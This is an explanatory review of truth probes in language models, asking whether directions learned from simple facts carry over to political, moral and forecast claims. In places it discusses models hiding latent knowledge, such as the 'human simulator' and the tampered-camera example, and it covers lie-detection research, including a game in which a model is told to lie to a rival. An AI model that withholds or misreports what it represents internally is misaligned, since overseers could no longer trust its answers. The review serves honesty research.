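# Do internal truth representations in language models extend to contested and value-laden claims?

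## What truth directions are and which claims count as contested

As a large language model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers that often differ in a regular way between true and false statements. Researchers call this pattern a truth direction. A simple classifier trained on the numbers, called a truth probe, can classify "Lyon is in France" as true and "Lyon is in Peru" as false without using anything the model writes. It is much less clear whether such a probe gives meaningful results for claims about politics, morality or the future.

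The doubt arises because the probes were trained on uncontroversial statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, filled templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and limited their main datasets to "simple, uncontroversial, and unambiguous" statements. When they used a broader set of claims from earlier work, they removed every claim on which the human labellers had disagreed. Even Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, who set out to test probes on political claims, trained them on uncontroversial ones. They had a language model write 9,192 statements from Wikipedia articles that had been screened to exclude politically or socially controversial subjects. In a typical pair, *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film in one statement and a romantic comedy in the other.

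People also ask chatbots questions that involve values, personal decisions and politics. For *Values in the wild*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025 and removed those that were purely factual or otherwise unlikely to involve values, which left about 44%. In a later sample of 639,000 conversations, from March and April 2026, Anthropic counted roughly 38,000 in which users asked what they themselves should do. Ethics was one of the nine domains these conversations covered. In an October 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, often to look up candidates' positions or check facts (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can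 mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

If truth directions extend to contested and value-laden claims, researchers could use a probe to detect when a chatbot gives a conservative and a liberal user different answers while its internal assessment stays the same. If they don't, a probe trained on statements about city locations will still output a number for every political claim, but that number will measure something other than the model's assessment of whether the claim is true.

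### From hidden states to truth scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state or activation. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta that appears in many probing studies, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*). A token's hidden state can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Researchers therefore often use the hidden state at the end of a sentence, such as at the full stop in "Lyon is in France.", because it can draw on the whole statement.

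A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space, and how far a hidden state lies along it can serve as a score. The search for directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines as the claim that meaningful concepts correspond to approximately linear directions in the hidden states. The evidence for it is strong, though the survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that other pictures of the geometry exist. Models also pack many features into overlapping parts of the same space, which is called superposition, so a direction estimated from a limited set of examples can pick up whatever else varied with the intended concept. When the examples are uncontroversial,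 whether a statement is true varies with whether it is widely believed.

A linear probe turns a hidden state into a score through a weighted sum. Call the hidden state h, the average hidden state over the training statements μ, and the probe's list of weights w, with one weight for each number. In the version that Poulis and colleagues use, the probe computes

w · (h − μ)

which means that it subtracts the average, multiplies each remaining number by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until true statements come out near 1 and false ones near 0, and the finished w is the truth direction. Suppose there were two numbers instead of 4,096, with weights of (2, −1). A statement whose hidden state, after subtracting the average, is (1.5, 1) gets a sum of 2 and a truth score of about 0.88. One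 at (−1, 0.5) gets −2.5, or about 0.08. The output looks like a probability of being true, but the arithmetic works on any hidden state whatever, and the probe will produce a number just as readily for "eating meat is wrong" or for a line from a soup recipe.

Studies usually grade probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUC). AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1.0, and a value near 0 means that the probe ranks the statements backwards. The measure requires no cut-off between "true" and "false", which is convenient but can make a probe look better than it is. In *Social Priors* (2026), a single truth direction, fitted on the model Qwen3-32B and then frozen, reached an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 on 200 held-out statements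 in each of 15 models. But with a cut-off that allowed only 1% false positives, it identified just half of the positives in the median model.

Those 200 statements were new to the probe but of the same kind as the ones it was trained on. A harder test is transfer, which is how well a probe trained on one kind of statement works on another, such as a city-location probe applied to the meanings of Spanish words. Applying the city-location probe to claims about the ethics of eating meat would also test transfer, but those claims differ much more from its training statements.

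A good AUROC shows that hidden states contain information about truth, but not whether the model uses that information when it writes. To test this, researchers use steering, which *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes as editing a network's internal representations. They either add a multiple of the direction v to the hidden states, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength, or remove the direction, and then see whether the output changes. For instance, Marks and Tegmark gave models a false statement, shifted the hidden states along the truth direction, and measured how far the models moved toward labelling the statement TRUE.

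A probe's results can also depend on whether it runs on a base model or a chat model. A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token in a large body of text, written by people with many different views. A chat model is the same model after further training to act as an assistant. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that this further training changes how different kinds of truth and lying relate to one another in the hidden states, so a result for a base model may not hold for the chat model that people talk to.

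### Latent knowledge

One reason to look inside a model, rather than just ask it questions, is that its answers may leave out information that it represents internally. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the classic example. A hypothetical AI system guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. The system picks plans by predicting what the camera will show. Under some plans, a thief tampers with the camera so that the owners still see a diamond on a pedestal. A model that predicts this footage correctly must somehow represent the tampering. That information is latent knowledge, and the problem is to get the model to report it.

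Suppose the owners train the model to answer questions, and reward it in cases simple enough for them to check. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different mechanisms would pass this training. A "direct translator" converts the model's own representation of the vault into an answer. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. The two agree whenever the humans are right, as they are in every training example.

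Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since formalised the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use "latent" to mean hidden from whoever is asking. Neptune, for example, was latent for astronomers who had inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not rule out methods that use a model's internals, but it does not show that any of them work.

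In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read a model's knowledge from its hidden states rather than from its written answers. One of their tests suggested that this was possible. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new question, so that a model imitating its context would answer the new one wrongly too. For the model UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the written answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of a probe on its hidden states rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

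All of this assumes that the claim in question has a correct answer. Burns and colleagues restrict their method to questions "with a well-defined answer", and Christiano and colleagues chose the camera example partly because facts about cameras are not "philosophically fraught". For a claim like "eating meat is wrong", the direct translator may have no fact to translate, and it is unclear which human the human simulator would simulate.

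### Contested, value-laden and unsettled claims

A claim is contested if sizeable groups of informed or politically engaged people disagree about it, whether or not evidence settles the matter. It is value-laden if it says what is good, right or ought to be done. It is unsettled if the available evidence does not fix an answer. Everyday talk of "controversial topics" runs these together, but they combine in different ways:

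| Kind of claim | Example | Contested? | Value-laden? | Unsettled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Lyon is in France | No | No | No |
| Fact disputed in public but settled by evidence | Massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 US election | Yes | No | No (it is false) |
| Open empirical question | A $15 minimum wage reduces employment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Moral claim that nearly everyone accepts | Lying to a jury is wrong | No | Yes | Depends on one's view of ethics |
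| Disputed moral claim | Eating meat is wrong | Yes | Yes | Depends on one's view of ethics |
| Forecast | People will land on Mars by 2040 | Somewhat | No | Yes, for now |

None of the three properties implies another. The voter-fraud claim is contested but neither value-laden nor unsettled. The claim about lying to a jury is value-laden, but hardly anyone disputes it. Ying and colleagues use sentences of this sort, such as "I told the jury the correct information", as their examples of ethical truth. The claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars is unsettled but not contested, because nobody knows whether it is true and nobody argues about it.

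Dividing claims into fact and opinion separates out only the value-laden ones. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), a US opinion survey, found that 62% of respondents can understand the difference between fact and opinion, while only 37% find it easy to know whether information is true. The category "political" is also too broad, because it covers several rows of the table. The political test statements of Kozlowski and colleagues include factual claims about climate change and election integrity, as well as actions involving abortion or gun ownership that people judge morally. A policy demand such as "Congress should set a $15 minimum wage" combines an open empirical question with a judgement about whose interests count for more.

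Claims can be unsettled for different reasons. The minimum-wage claim has an answer for any given place and period, but the evidence is hard to interpret. The Mars claim is about an event that has not yet happened, and everyone will know the answer by the end of 2040. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a fact to discover about the morality of eating meat. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) avoids that dispute by replacing a contested claim x with "agent A asserts x". Whether a particular activist has said that eating meat is wrong is an ordinary fact, whatever the status of the moral claim. But this changes the question, because a complete record of who asserts what would still not show whether eating meat is wrong. The paper acknowledges this and does not guarantee that its proposed AI system would converge on moral truth.

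A single yes or no cannot answer whether truth directions extend to "contested and value-laden claims", because what counts as a good result differs from row to row. The voter fraud claim should score low however many people believe it, and a middling score would suggest that the probe is sensitive to public agreement. If the jury claim scored high and its opposite scored low, that would be a sign that a signal learned from facts extends to undisputed moral statements. If the probe handled the jury claim but failed on meat-eating, the dispute would be the more likely cause. Without the jury result, a failure on meat-eating could come from either the dispute or the moral content. The minimum wage and Mars claims should not score at either extreme, but a middling score is hard to interpret, since a probe may give one because the model represents uncertainty or because the sentence resembles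 nothing in the training data.

Disputed moral claims are also hard to score because AUROC needs a label for every statement, and no label for "eating meat is wrong" would satisfy all sides. For their controversial statements, Kozlowski and colleagues used opposing pairs, with one statement they expected liberals to endorse and one they expected conservatives to endorse. A language model generated these expectations, and the researchers treat them as hypotheses about partisan endorsement, not about which side is correct. Scores on such pairs can show which side a probe's output favours, but not whether the output is accurate. Another option is to compare the probe's score with the model's default belief, which is the answer it gives consistently as a plain assistant when nothing in the conversation pushes it to say otherwise. This comparison doesn't require agreement about ethics, but it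 tests only whether the probe matches the model's belief, not whether eating meat is wrong.

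## How truth probes are built and how well they carry over between factual topics

To interpret a truth probe's score for "eating meat is wrong", we first need to know how well such probes classify facts outside their training data. Their accuracy varies widely. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers can classify translations of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy, while probes trained on city locations sometimes reverse the ranking of true and false sentences containing "not". Much of this variation comes from how researchers build the probe, which layer's hidden states they use, and how capable the model is.

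### From labelled statements to a direction

To build a truth probe, researchers usually start with a list of statements labelled true or false. They run each statement through the model, typically without asking a question about it, and save one hidden state from a chosen token and layer.

Marks and Tegmark made this choice with an experiment called patching. They gave models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family a prompt that ended in the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and recorded how strongly each model favoured TRUE or FALSE as the next word. Then they replaced one hidden state at a time with its counterpart from a run in which the city was Toronto. Replacing the hidden states over the city's name changed the answer, as expected, but so did replacing those over the end of the sentence and its full stop. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the model probably stores its assessment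 of the whole statement there, and they trained their probes on those hidden states. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose the layer with the highest ratio of variance between the true and false groups to variance within each group. For Llama 3.1 8B this was layer 12, counting from zero.

The simplest way to get a direction from the saved hidden states is to average the true ones, average the false ones, and subtract:

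θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

In what Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing, the truth direction is θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the mean hidden state of the true statements and μ⁻ is the mean of the false ones. Once the data are centred, the truth score of a new hidden state h is σ(θ · h), so the method involves no optimisation.

Logistic regression, the more common method, searches for the weights θ and offset b that make the following quantity as small as possible:

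(1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(θ · hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The label yᵢ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. A statement adds almost nothing to the sum if it lands far on the correct side, and a lot if it lands far on the wrong side. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without such a limit, a probe can easily fit accidents of the training data, because it often has more weights than examples. Poulis and colleagues, for instance, fit 4,096 weights to 1,116 statements about cities.

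The two methods can give different directions. Suppose that hidden states have only two numbers, and that they depend both on whether a statement is true and on how famous the city in it is:

- true, famous city: (3, 2)
- true, obscure city: (−1, −2)
- false, famous city: (1, 2)
- false, obscure city: (−3, −2)

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). Taking the dot product of each statement with this vector gives scores of 6, −2, 2 and −6, which puts the true statement about the obscure city and the false statement about the famous one on the wrong side of zero. Logistic regression with a very small penalty instead finds a direction along (1, −1). The scores are then proportional to 1, 1, −1 and −1, so all four statements are classified correctly.

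Changing a false statement into a true one about the same city adds exactly (2, 0) to the hidden state, which is the vector the difference of means found. Logistic regression's direction, (1, −1), is more accurate because it subtracts out the effect of fame, but that works only as long as fame affects new statements in the same way. Marks and Tegmark therefore use two versions of their probe. For test statements of the same kind as the training data, they compute σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ h), where Σ is the covariance within the true and false groups, and this corrects for features like fame. For other kinds of statement, they use the plain difference of means.

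### Contrast-Consistent Search

Labels are the main difficulty for contested claims, so a method that needs none would be attractive. Burns and colleagues proposed one, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which relies on a statement and its negation having opposite truth values.

CCS turns each yes-no question into two texts. For "Are cats mammals?", one text (x⁺) ends in "Yes" and the other (x⁻) ends in "No". The model processes both, and CCS takes a hidden state from each. Since the most obvious difference between them is the final word, CCS subtracts the average of all the "Yes" hidden states from every "Yes" hidden state, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each result into a number p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe to reduce the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

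L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

If the probe gives the "Yes" text 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to every text would have zero consistency loss but couldn't tell the two answers apart, and its confidence loss would be 0.25 per question. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The average here is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

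These losses do not determine which end of the direction is "true". A probe that gave every correct answer 0 and every incorrect answer 1 would also have a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on the test set in their evaluation, though they also describe a way to choose between the two labellings without labelled data.

They tested CCS on ten datasets, including factual questions, common-sense reasoning and judging whether film reviews were positive. Averaged over five models, CCS answered 71.2% correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained on labels. The gap between CCS and logistic regression was wider for GPT-J, at 61.7% against 78.1%. Like today's chatbots, GPT-J is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before it. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're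 Lying, Mr. Model*, later investigated why CCS does poorly on autoregressive models.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features, not only knowledge, can satisfy CCS's consistency conditions. This problem matters more for contested claims because, given pairs of opposing political statements, a direction that separates liberal from conservative positions could have as low a loss as one that separates true from false.

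### The early results on simple facts

Burns and colleagues published their method in late 2022. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a supervised probe, using a small neural network instead of a linear probe. They trained it on true and false statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, with topics including cities and chemical elements. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) report both the original results and their own rerun in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*. With hidden states from layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, probes averaged 83% accuracy on the unseen topic in both the original and the rerun. Asking a language model directly had given 56%. The probes' accuracy varied widely by topic and was 92% for cities and 69% for chemical elements.

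Servedio and colleagues also point out that the test was easy. Azaria and Mitchell had made most of their false statements by swapping in random values, which produced sentences a language model would hardly ever write, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". When Azaria and Mitchell tested their probes on 245 sentences that the model OPT-6.7B had generated, accuracy was at most 64%, or 71% after they adjusted the cut-off between true and false.

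Marks and Tegmark tested whether probes of this kind detect truth or just plausible text. In most datasets the two are correlated, because a model gives a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is in". Negation changes this, since "France" is also the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". In the negated city statements, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on datasets where true statements were probable and worse than chance on those where true statements were improbable. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred much better, at least in the larger models, so they must have used something beyond probability.

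For false statements, they scored steering on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels the statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means from city statements and their negations scored 0.85, and logistic regression on the same data scored 0.33, even though the two classified the test statements about equally well. The example with famous cities suggests that logistic regression may score lower because its direction subtracts out other features, so adding it to a hidden state changes those features too. In the 70-billion-parameter model the gap was smaller, at 0.81 against 0.61.

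A large steering effect on one dataset is not enough to establish that a direction represents truth. The difference-of-means direction from the likely and unlikely text classified truth poorly, but still scored 0.70 for steering in the 13-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish translations they used for the test, but they list the result as an open question.

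### Why negated statements break a probe

Soon after Azaria and Mitchell's paper, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that its probes did badly on statements containing the word "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure by finding that truth affects hidden states along two directions. A general direction, t_G, separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. A polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, also separates them, but the other way round for negated statements. Leaving aside topic and other features, the hidden state of a statement is then roughly

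h = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The second term flips when the word "not" appears and the truth value stays the same. Marks and Tegmark had already suggested a plausible reading of such a feature, which is "close association": Lyon and France go together, and both appear in "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is not in France".

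For example, let μ be zero, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements has the direction (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). Training it on all four kinds of statement gives (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0).

| Statement | Hidden state | Score, affirmative training only | Score, both kinds in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
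| Lyon is in Peru (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Lyon is not in Peru (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Lyon is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The probe trained on affirmative statements classifies them perfectly, with wide margins, but gets every negated statement wrong, so its AUROC on those is 0, where chance would be 0.5. More generally, when t_G and t_P are at right angles, this probe gives a true negated statement a score of 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²). It therefore classifies negated statements correctly if the general direction is longer than the polarity-sensitive one, and gets them backwards if it is shorter. With t_G = (2, 0) and t_P = (0, 1), for example, the same training procedure would have produced a probe that carries over to negation.

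Bürger and colleagues repaired the problem by training on affirmative and negated statements together and treating polarity separately. Their method is called Training of Truth and Polarity Direction, or TTPD. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, set it out as an algorithm. It finds the truth direction by least squares,

θ_t = (X̄ᵀX̄)⁻¹ X̄ᵀ y

where X̄ holds the centred hidden states and y the labels. It then uses logistic regression to find a separate direction, θ_p, that predicts whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Each hidden state is now just two numbers, its positions along θ_t and θ_p, and a final classifier combines them into a truth score.

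TTPD also worked outside the simple statements it was trained on. In 52 scenarios in which the model itself produced lies, it classified 93.8% of cases correctly. An earlier summary reported accuracies in such scenarios of 95% for TTPD, 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. A reader of that summary asked whether the general direction might combine several features, such as truth and the language of the text, in which case it could fail on French. Bürger and colleagues replied that they could not rule this out, but that the direction had worked on new topics, new types of statement and different punctuation.

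Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new statements of that form from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 and then recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had done their analysis, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-sensitive one. Two directions may therefore be needed only at a transitional stage of the model's processing, and a researcher who probes a later layer may not need to correct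 for polarity.

### Do probes transfer between tasks?

Transfer to negation also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using eight models of increasing capability. They counted a probe as successful on a topic if its AUROC was above 0.5, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four with Llama 3.1 8B, five with Llama 3.1 70B and all six with its chat version. Four different types of probe gave similar results for the more capable models, so Bao and colleagues attribute the failures in less capable models to the models and not to the probes.

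To check that the probes weren't creating the pattern themselves, they also replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers. Probes trained on the resulting hidden states reached AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.58 on new statements about animals, while all four reached 1.0 with the real weights. The model must therefore acquire the pattern in training. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe one way this could happen. In real text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so a model that distinguishes the two kinds of text will predict the next words better. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on artificial data with this property. It first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false statements along a line.

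Question answering is a harder test of transfer because its format differs from the training statements. Bao and colleagues applied probes trained on simple facts to MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and to TriviaQA, which has trivia questions. The probes did better than chance on both. On MMLU, putting wrongly answered examples before the question made almost no difference, and probes trained on MMLU itself generally did worse than those trained on simple facts.

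Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter answers to TriviaQA questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B generate 20 answers to each question, of which 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. It therefore kept about 93% of the correct answers but also accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong ones. The probe did transfer to TriviaQA, but it separated correct from wrong answers far less well than on simple facts, where separation was near-perfect.

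Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached a much more negative conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a chat model, answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression probe on the hidden state at the end of the answer and tested it on the other six. Probes transferred well among the general-knowledge datasets, but those for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer.

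To find out why, Azizian and colleagues compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was below 0.5 for most pairs, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two datasets between which probes transferred well. They then trained probes that could use only a small share of the 3,584 numbers in each hidden state. Most pairs of these probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used.

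"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results. A cosine similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so many of the probes could be considerably more similar than chance would produce. The similarity between two probes correlated with how well they transferred at 0.59, which means it accounted for only about a third of the variation in transfer.

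Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six of seven datasets and tested them on the seventh, and performance dropped substantially. Weighted sums of the other six probes' directions didn't recover the direction of the probe trained on the target task, and a more complex network with 16 specialised parts did no better than a linear probe. They also tried to keep the share of wrong answers accepted as correct below 30%. With ordinary probes, that share averaged 34% and was 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious method brought the average down to 9% but accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

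The two groups disagree partly because Bao and colleagues mostly label whether a given sentence is true, while Azizian and colleagues label whether the model's own answer is correct. If a model makes a mistake in a calculation and never detects it, its hidden states may contain no sign that the answer is wrong. The results on factual recall are also closer than the conclusions suggest, since both groups tested the model's own answers there and found that probes transferred.

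Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes on over 40 datasets and found that a wider variety of data improved transfer significantly, while the number of examples mattered less. Six datasets may have been too few. Ying and colleagues argue that even if a model has a general direction, a probe can fail to transfer because its training data did not reveal that direction.

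### The effects of difficulty and instructions

Comparisons between tasks like biology and mathematics vary many things at once. Poulis and colleagues instead kept the subject fixed and increased the number of steps needed to check a statement. Their easiest factual statements require one fact, such as which country Paris is in. Harder ones combine two facts, and the hardest require counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund."

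Probes trained on single city facts transferred well to negations and pairs of facts, but badly to counting. Counting over two cities caused little trouble, probably because the model can check each city separately, but problems began at three cities. A probe trained on the two-city statements had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained directly on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so the hidden states did contain information about whether those statements were true, but along a different direction. Transfer declined similarly in arithmetic, where a probe trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three.

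These failures occur on statements that involve no disagreement, values or unfamiliar facts. Even when a model can correctly locate every city on the list, a factual probe on its hidden states can do little better than guessing. Poulis and colleagues caution that their harder statements were also longer, which may explain some of the decline, and that they tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

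They also found that the truth direction can change when a question comes before the statement. In one condition, the prompt was only "The city of Paris is in France." In another, the question "Is the following correct?" came first. For simple city facts, the truth directions from the two conditions were almost at right angles, and a probe trained without the question lost much of its accuracy at some layers when the question was present. Directions from different wordings of the question, however, were closely aligned.

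Probes also transferred better when the prompt asked the model to assess correctness. Without that request, probes trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred only weakly to city facts. With it in both the training and test prompts, the AUROC rose to 0.96. A model may be less likely to compute whether a statement is correct when the prompt doesn't ask for it. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) studied added context more generally, in four models. The truth directions with and without context were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in the middle layers. Context usually pushed true and false statements further apart.

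### The baseline for contested claims

On simple facts, probes can reach an AUROC close to 1.0 in a capable model at a well-chosen layer. A lower score on political and moral claims should not automatically be attributed to their being contested, because these claims can also be harder to assess. Assessing "A $15 minimum wage reduces employment", for example, means combining several pieces of information, so it is more like the counting task than like "Lyon is in France". A factual probe that scored 0.6 on economic claims with known answers would be doing about as well as the two-city probe did on five-city lists.

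A fairer comparison uses factual statements that match the contested ones in length, grammar and the number of steps needed to assess them, and tests both at the same layer with the same prompt. It also needs negated versions of the statements. If a probe gives a high score to both "eating meat is wrong" and "eating meat is not wrong", it is probably responding to something the sentences share, such as their topic. If it separates affirmative moral statements correctly but reverses the negated ones, it may have been applied at a layer where the polarity-sensitive direction still dominates, and a later layer might give a different result.

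The comparison also needs a probe trained directly on the contested claims, with labels taken from something measurable, such as the model's default belief. In the counting task, the gap between 0.57 and 0.82 showed that the model had information the two-city probe missed. Without the 0.82 result, the two-city probe's failure could equally have meant that the model had no assessment of the statements. A directly trained probe has a weakness on political claims, because it can succeed by learning which side a statement belongs to. In Ravfogel and colleagues' account, truth directions arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. Claims from one political camp also tend to appear near each other, so a model could learn to separate the camps in the same way.

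Suppose a probe trained on factual statements scores 0.6 on undisputed moral statements like "lying to a jury is wrong". If it also scores 0.6 on matched factual statements, the moral content may not be what lowers the score. If it scores near 1.0 on the matched factual statements, and a probe trained on moral statements does well on the moral ones, the model probably represents moral claims along a different direction from factual claims.

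## What a truth probe may be reading instead of truth

Even if a probe trained on facts gave "lying to a jury is wrong" a high score and its opposite a low one, that would not establish that the probe measures truth. A high score has at least six possible explanations:

- The claim is true.
- The model believes it, meaning that it is the model's default belief.
- Sentences like it are common in the text the model learned from.
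- Most people believe it.
- Reliable sources, such as encyclopaedias, state it.
- The speaker whose words the model is currently producing would endorse it.

Belief differs from truth because a model can be wrong. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests for a default belief by sampling five answers to each question from the ordinary assistant. A model that gave the same wrong answer five times would have a false default belief.

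For "Lyon is in France", all six explanations predict a high score. For contested claims, they predict different scores:

| What the score may track | "Lyon is in France" | "Massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 US election" | "Eating meat is wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | High | Low | Depends on one's view of ethics |
| The model's belief | High | Low, if the model normally denies it | Follows the model's usual answer, if it has one |
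| How common such sentences are | High | Possibly high, since people repeat the claim even to reject it | Depends on how often people write this and how often the opposite |
| Popular belief | High | Middling, since a sizeable group believes it | Probably low, since most people eat meat |
| Reliable sources | High | Low | Middling, since encyclopaedias describe the dispute without taking a side |
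| Endorsement by the current speaker | High for almost anyone | High for someone who thinks the election was stolen | High for a vegan activist, low for a cattle farmer |

A low score for the voter fraud claim would be correct, but a probe that tracked what reliable sources say would also give it a low score. A score of 0.2 for "eating meat is wrong" would be harder to interpret. The model may normally answer that eating meat is acceptable, the probe may be tracking majority opinion, or the earlier conversation may have led the model to write as a farmer would.

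### Why labelled facts leave the question open

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue that this ambiguity is built into supervised probes. Such a probe learns to predict labels, which match the truth only if the labellers are right. Researchers therefore have to use statements they can label confidently. Levinstein and Herrmann consider some statements too debatable or ambiguous for this, including that a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment and that we are morally responsible for our choices.

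But leaving out such statements makes truth coincide with other properties in the data. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven that a probe might track, including being true and socially acceptable to say, being true or believed by most Westerners, and being believed by some particular person. A probe that tracked any of these would have done well on their test data. They compare this to an image classifier trained only on cows on grass and camels on sand, which then labels a cow on a beach as a camel.

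Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If labellers mark a popular misconception as true, a probe that tracks popular belief will fit the data better than one that tracks truth. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about the human simulator, which answers as a person would. Because people supply the labels, simulating people is in a sense the correct way to predict the labels. If the labellers ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator over the direct translator. Even without mistakes, it isn't obvious which one training would find.

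A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person on its own, so it could act as a human simulator only if the language model already computes what people would believe and represents it along a direction. That is plausible for a model trained to predict what people write. On contested claims, it would also matter whose beliefs the model represents, since labellers who all agree about Lyon may disagree about eating meat.

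In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect one or the other.

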